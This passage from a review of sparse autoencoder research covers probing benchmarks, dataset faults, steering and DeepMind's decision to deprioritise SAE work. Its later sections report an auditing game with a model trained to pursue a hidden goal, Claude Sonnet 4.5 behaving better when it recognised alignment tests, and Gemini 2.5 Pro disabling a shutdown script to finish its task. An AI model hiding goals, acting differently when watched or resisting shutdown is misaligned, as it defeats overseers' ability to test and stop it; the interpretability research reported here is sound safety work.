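
The same team then trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, while holding parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. If a high probing score means that an SAE has learned the model's concepts, these restricted SAEs should score much lower than fully trained ones. On SAEBench's probing test, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs and 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that large numbers of latents can inflate the score, because some of them will match a concept by chance.

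The restricted SAEs were less random than this may suggest. A probe uses only the encoder's output, and two of the three versions restricted the decoder but left the encoder free to learn. One of those two also let the decoder's directions move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction. The third version, the strictest for probing, kept the encoder's directions random and scored 0.65 in one comparison, against 0.70 for the fully trained SAE. Training helped somewhat, but a good probing score is weak evidence that the latents are the model's own concepts. The paper likewise presents its results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

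Dense probes have trouble with some artificial data too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests new combinations of known concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. When there were more concepts than dimensions, linear probes and SAEs failed, but sparse coding succeeded. For each activation, sparse coding runs a separate search for the few directions that add up to it. A more thorough search does not always help, though. In SynthSAEBench, an SAE that selected its latents one after another had the best reconstructions but poor F1 scores.

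### Newer designs and possible causes

If imperfect SAEs are the problem, better ones should close the gap. *Shaped SAEs* introduces a design that learns to rescale and rotate activations before matching them to its latents, and uses the same directions to detect concepts as to rebuild activations. It made clear gains on SAEBench, but these mostly did not carry over to the 113 datasets. At one of the two layers tested there, an older Matryoshka SAE did better in the only setting where the two could be compared. The paper's statement that improved SAEs "have addressed" the objections from the 113-dataset study therefore goes beyond its results. Its tests on those datasets also covered only standard conditions, without scarce, noisy or shifted data.

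*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) describes a flaw in SAE training that might seem to explain the weak probes. Language models produce extremely large values in a few entries of the activation on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan found that these values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. SAEs then use dozens of latents to rebuild that direction, and these latents differ between training runs. Removing the direction before training made the most important latents far more consistent between runs.

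It changed average probing accuracy with 20 latents by less than one percentage point in every model. Gemma-2-9B, the main model in the 113-dataset study, was also the least affected by the problem originally, with 70% of its variance along the dominant direction. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

Delisle and Tan also recently compared SAE probes with dense probes. They averaged accuracy over four datasets on sentiment, news topics and emotions, with up to 2,000 training examples per class. Both kinds of probe used the average over up to 64 tokens. The SAE results below are for ordinary SAEs, without the correction.

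| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

The gap narrows as the number of latents increases, just as adding latents steadily improved results on the 113 datasets. These SAEs were fairly small and were trained on only five million activations, so larger ones might do better.

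SAE probes may have an advantage when most of the positive examples are synthetic. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tests spam detection with as few as one to ten real spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. The researchers had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped the best probes, but increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made results worse on average, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. SAE probes kept improving even at those levels. This resembles the Rakuten result, but it comes from one easy task, and the paper's main findings are about the training data rather than which probe is best.

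### Detecting and steering concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. They took 500 concepts per task from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and trained the competing methods on 144 synthetic examples per concept. SAEs were not competitive at either task. The best detectors were simple methods, such as taking the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, and the best way to steer the model was prompting. Later work suggests that SAEs steered poorly partly because of how the latents were chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to topics using labelled forum posts instead of automatic descriptions, and set the steering strength separately for each latent. They filtered latents partly by a score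 from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that estimates how well a latent can steer the model. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still did worse than prompting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not always the best ones for producing it. These papers strengthen the case for steering with SAEs but don't change the detection result. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they can be used without it.

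## Finding unexpected concepts, and the dispute over what SAEs are worth

The tests described so far all begin with a concept that someone has already named. Researchers can also use SAEs without naming a concept first. They compare two sets of texts, find the latents that differ most between them, and read the latents' descriptions to learn what separates the sets. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on their own datasets and found faults in some of them.

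### Faults in the datasets

For each dataset, the team tested 128 leading latents one at a time and had GPT-4o describe the best one. Some descriptions fitted the task. For example, the best latent for identifying male historical figures was active on "references to female individuals", which works just as well. For a task about Italy, GPT-4o described the best latent as "names of researchers and scientific authors", which was wrong even though the latent had an AUC of 0.989. Among the stranger results, a latent for strings of numbers partly predicted whether a headline dated from Barack Obama's presidency (AUC 0.782).

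A result like that suggests a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the concept. The team confirmed one in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. A probe that uses only the last token could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

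The other fault was in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent from the million-latent SAE seemed to respond to bad grammar, with an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical turned out to be ungrammatical. The team then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. CoLA's creators had earlier found 13% disagreement when they checked the labels with native English speakers, so some of the 25% may be the language models' mistakes.

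The team took the majority vote as the correct answer and compared three classifiers trained on the original labels: the single latent, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and logistic regression. All three were about equally accurate overall. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent did best, the 128-latent probe came second, and logistic regression was considerably worse.

Overall, the latent was no more accurate at judging grammar than the dense probe, so if it did better on the mislabelled sentences, it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. For example, suppose 25 of 100 sentences have wrong labels. A classifier that gets 15 of those right and 60 of the other 75 scores 75%, and so does one that gets 5 and 70 right. The latent reproduced fewer of the annotators' mistakes, probably because a probe with one latent has little capacity to learn them. The team had hoped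 for this kind of benefit in the label-noise test, but it did not appear there on average.

The team first thought that only SAE probes could reveal such faults. Nanda then suggested applying the logistic regression probes to ordinary text to see which tokens scored highest. Across 2.8 million tokens, the human-versus-ChatGPT probe scored punctuation highest. On CoLA, most of the sentences that were labeled grammatical but that logistic regression marked as ungrammatical were indeed ungrammatical. Dense probes could therefore expose both faults, although by then the team knew what to look for.

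The SAE still made the search considerably easier, according to the authors' post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, because Neuronpedia already had the latents and their descriptions. They also expected the dense method to miss some faults. A dense probe gives one combined score per token, so a spurious pattern that is only its second or third most important component may never show up in the top-ranked tokens. An SAE probe shows its components separately. They suggested that a timed benchmark of this kind of investigation might favour SAEs.

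Smith and colleagues had a similar experience at DeepMind while preparing their data on harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to represent question marks. The harmless set included questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They doubted that they would have noticed this using dense probes alone, but thought they could plausibly have found such patterns without SAEs given more time. They also pointed out that, because the fault is in the data, a researcher can look for it with an SAE trained on a small open model, then use the cleaned data for a larger model that has no SAE.

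### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues turned this difference between uses into a general defence of SAEs, which they presented at ICML in 2026. They argue that the concept is an input in detection and steering, where the researcher names it at the start, but an output in discovery. They contend that the negative results, including the 113-dataset study and AxBench, all concern known concepts, and that SAEs are especially good at finding unknown ones. An unknown concept in this sense can still be a familiar one. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on a headline.

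Their best evidence comes from an earlier study led by Movva, one of the paper's two lead authors. The researchers looked for concepts that predict engagement with news headlines, or the party of a speaker in Congress. They trained an SAE on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts), selected the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest get more clicks. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting phrases or selecting entries from the raw embeddings. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

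The other main example is Anthropic's work on tracing how a language model produces an answer. Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a later layer's output instead of rebuilding the same layer's activation. They asked the model to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for words rhyming with "it" and for "rabbit" were active, and the line ended in "rabbit". The researchers confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme by altering these latents. For the sum 36 + 59, they found one latent for answers ending in 5 and another for adding roughly 40 and 50, which together give 95. Few people would have thought to train a probe for either. However, Peng and colleagues cite no competing method for this kind of work, so the example shows that transcoders can find unexpected concepts but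 not that simpler tools would have missed them.

Peng and colleagues also explain why a flawed latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. The "living room" latent that failed in French was a poor detector, and no later step could correct its errors. In discovery, researchers need the latent only to suggest a hypothesis. They can then test that hypothesis by labeling the texts directly, which should expose a misleading description.

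The dataset faults fit this account only partly. In each case the SAE did point to something nobody was looking for. But dense probes found two of the same faults, so a method for known concepts can also turn up unknown ones if someone examines what it responds to. The baselines that Peng and colleagues list for the headline study do not include examining dense probes in this way. There are exceptions for known concepts too, since Rakuten's personal-data filter successfully used SAE probes on concepts named in advance. Peng and colleagues cite that result and accept that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts, but their claim is about where SAEs have the greater advantage.

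An "auditing game" that Sam Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran in 2025 offers a more troubling comparison. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to find it. This looks like an ideal case for discovery, and SAEs did help to extract the goal. But Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning rather than exact wording, was also a good method. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team explain that search worked because the players had a dataset containing some of the obviously suspicious documents used to implant the goal. The team doubted that searching for such documents would work on a real model with a hidden goal. The game therefore leaves open how much SAEs would add when no such documents are available.

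Images provide a stricter test, because researchers can check discovered concepts against labels that they withheld. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the activations of an image model and checked whether any latent matched each labelled category, such as "person" or "toilet", in a separate set of photographs. About 26% of categories had a reasonably good match among the SAE's latents, compared with 8% for the best of three older unsupervised methods. The SAE's size explains at most part of this advantage. It had 16,384 latents, many more than the 256 components of principal component analysis, one of the older methods, but k-means clustering had the same number of clusters as the SAE had latents and matched only 3% of categories. K-means did slightly better than the SAE on one measure, the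 purity of the image patches that activated a unit most strongly.

Beattie and colleagues also ranked latents by how well they separated butterfly subspecies that mimic one another. The top latents corresponded to markings that experts already use to tell the subspecies apart. The team describes all these results as rediscovery and leaves finding a trait that no biologist has described to future work.

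### DeepMind's decision

In a March 2025 post on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team would give lower priority to "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. The team would keep using SAEs as tools.

They called their own probing result disheartening but not enough to justify the change. It mattered because SAEs had also done poorly in other tests, including the 113-dataset study, AxBench's steering experiments, and an attempt by Farrell and colleagues to make a model forget knowledge about biological weapons, in which adjusting SAE latents worked less well than simpler methods. Where SAEs had beaten good baselines, the task usually seemed contrived. In one case, researchers with few labelled examples had used SAE latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text searches.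 An SAE would be expected to capture a concept as simple as whether a piece of text is a regular expression.

The latents also had defects. Weak activations often did not fit a latent's description, and latents often failed to activate on texts that did fit. In feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some texts, which leaves unexpected gaps in the general latent's activations. Smith and colleagues doubted that all of these defects could be fixed, and were unsure whether a single true set of concepts exists for an SAE to find.

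They argued mainly from the pattern of failures, because nobody knows which tasks suit SAEs and a single bad result therefore proves little. But if SAEs were a large step forward, they argued, good uses should not be so hard to find. The field had invested heavily in SAEs, hoping they would transform the rest of interpretability. That now looked unlikely, so the researchers speculated that the field had over-invested.

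The team still thought SAEs were promising for investigating puzzling behaviour in models, and did not claim that they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It admitted that it could not tell which defects were fixable, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems. It wanted fewer papers that merely improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, and more that explained a known defect and showed that a change in training removed it. It also saw value in SAEs of acceptable quality that needed less compute. The team planned to study differences between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

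### Would a perfect SAE have done better?

In an exchange on X that he copied beneath the post, Marks accepted DeepMind's experiments but disputed what they showed. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into readable latents and left nothing out, a probe on a few of those latents might generalise no better than a dense probe. He thought the negative results were valuable as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general, though in a setting where he had seen little reason to expect it to help.

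The respondent, apparently Nanda, argued that anyone who justifies SAEs by their usefulness must expect them to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but thought a large gap implied that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE was bad. He also stressed that the decision rested on many results, and that the probing experiment was only the most emotionally salient of them.

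Marks is right that a poor sparse probe does not by itself show that an SAE is poor. But his argument does not cover DeepMind's dense probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, which also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The perfect SAE he imagines would have kept the information this probe lacked, so existing SAEs are partly at fault. This result does not show how much a better SAE would help.

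Marks also separated two lessons that people draw when a simple baseline matches an SAE. The first is that SAEs deserve less credit than they seemed to, and the second is that the task never needed interpretability. He put the semantic-search result almost entirely under the second lesson, because searching documents does not involve looking inside the model. But when a dense probe reveals a spurious correlation, someone is still interpreting the model's activations, so the credit mostly moves from SAEs to another interpretability method. He does not count a dense probe used purely as a classifier as interpretability, since nobody has to understand what it has learned.

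Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that infers people's professions from short biographies and can rely on their gender to do so. They removed the latents that seemed to concern gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Because they already knew they were looking for gender, this is not the kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues emphasise. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He saw more value in cases where people know what they want to detect or remove but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, it is hard to collect data that distinguishes a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its human judges believe, because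 the two often give the same answers.

A simple baseline, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also worked well. This made Marks less confident that his method would succeed on harder tasks, though he still thought the idea was sound. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

### A wider verdict

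Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the broader conclusion much further in May 2025. Their essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* uses DeepMind's decision as one piece of evidence against the whole attempt to explain a model by its smallest parts. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They argue that a modern model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie.

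Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to past disappointments, including saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on. In 2018, researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random values. Heap and colleagues found readable latents in SAEs trained on random language models, which raises much the same worry about SAEs. Hendrycks and Hiscott would spend less on mechanistic interpretability and more on "top-down" methods, which study patterns across many neurons at once. Hendrycks helped develop one of these methods, representation engineering, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives.

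DeepMind's result supports part of their case. The best method in the harmful-request test used a single direction in the activations, which is closer to what they recommend than to a catalogue of small parts. Their claim that returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" fits less well with the discovery work, including the planned rhyme. In the newsletter edition of their essay, they also overstate DeepMind's decision by writing that the company gave lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. On the website, they correctly limit the change to SAEs.

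### From decomposition to practical tasks

By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved partway towards the critics' position. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and in the longer *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they described giving up the aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. They now wanted each project to have a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a safety problem on future ones. Researchers would try the simplest methods on it first. The team still considered reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several and did not ask everyone to abandon it.

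SAEs were their main example of how things had gone wrong. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity. Looking back, they thought they had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation readable, because nobody knew how much reconstruction error was too much. They had learned far more from practical tests. Much like Peng and colleagues, they concluded that SAEs are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

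They supported this with Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Nanda's team admitted that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier. Google DeepMind also said the direction itself might contain something related to misbehaviour, which would inflate the 8%, but did not think it did. Test awareness was a known concept before anyone steered against it, so the case fits the division that Peng and colleagues propose.

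Another of the team's examples fits that division less well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers did not know why, so they were looking for an unknown concept. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They never needed to look at its activations. SAEs used for discovery therefore have to compete with reading what a model writes as well as with probes, at least for models that reason in plain language.

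DeepMind kept making SAEs. Later in December it released Gemma Scope 2, which it called the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that fundamental SAE research was a lower priority, so the release did not reverse that decision. The release does address some of the faults that had troubled the team. The SAEs use Matryoshka training, and every SAE for a base model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, whereas the original suite's chat SAEs were not trained on the model's own replies.

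In the technical paper for the release, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) said they were responding to a surge of work using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour in several steps. The suite therefore includes transcoders that span several layers, the kind of tool Anthropic had used to trace the rhyme.
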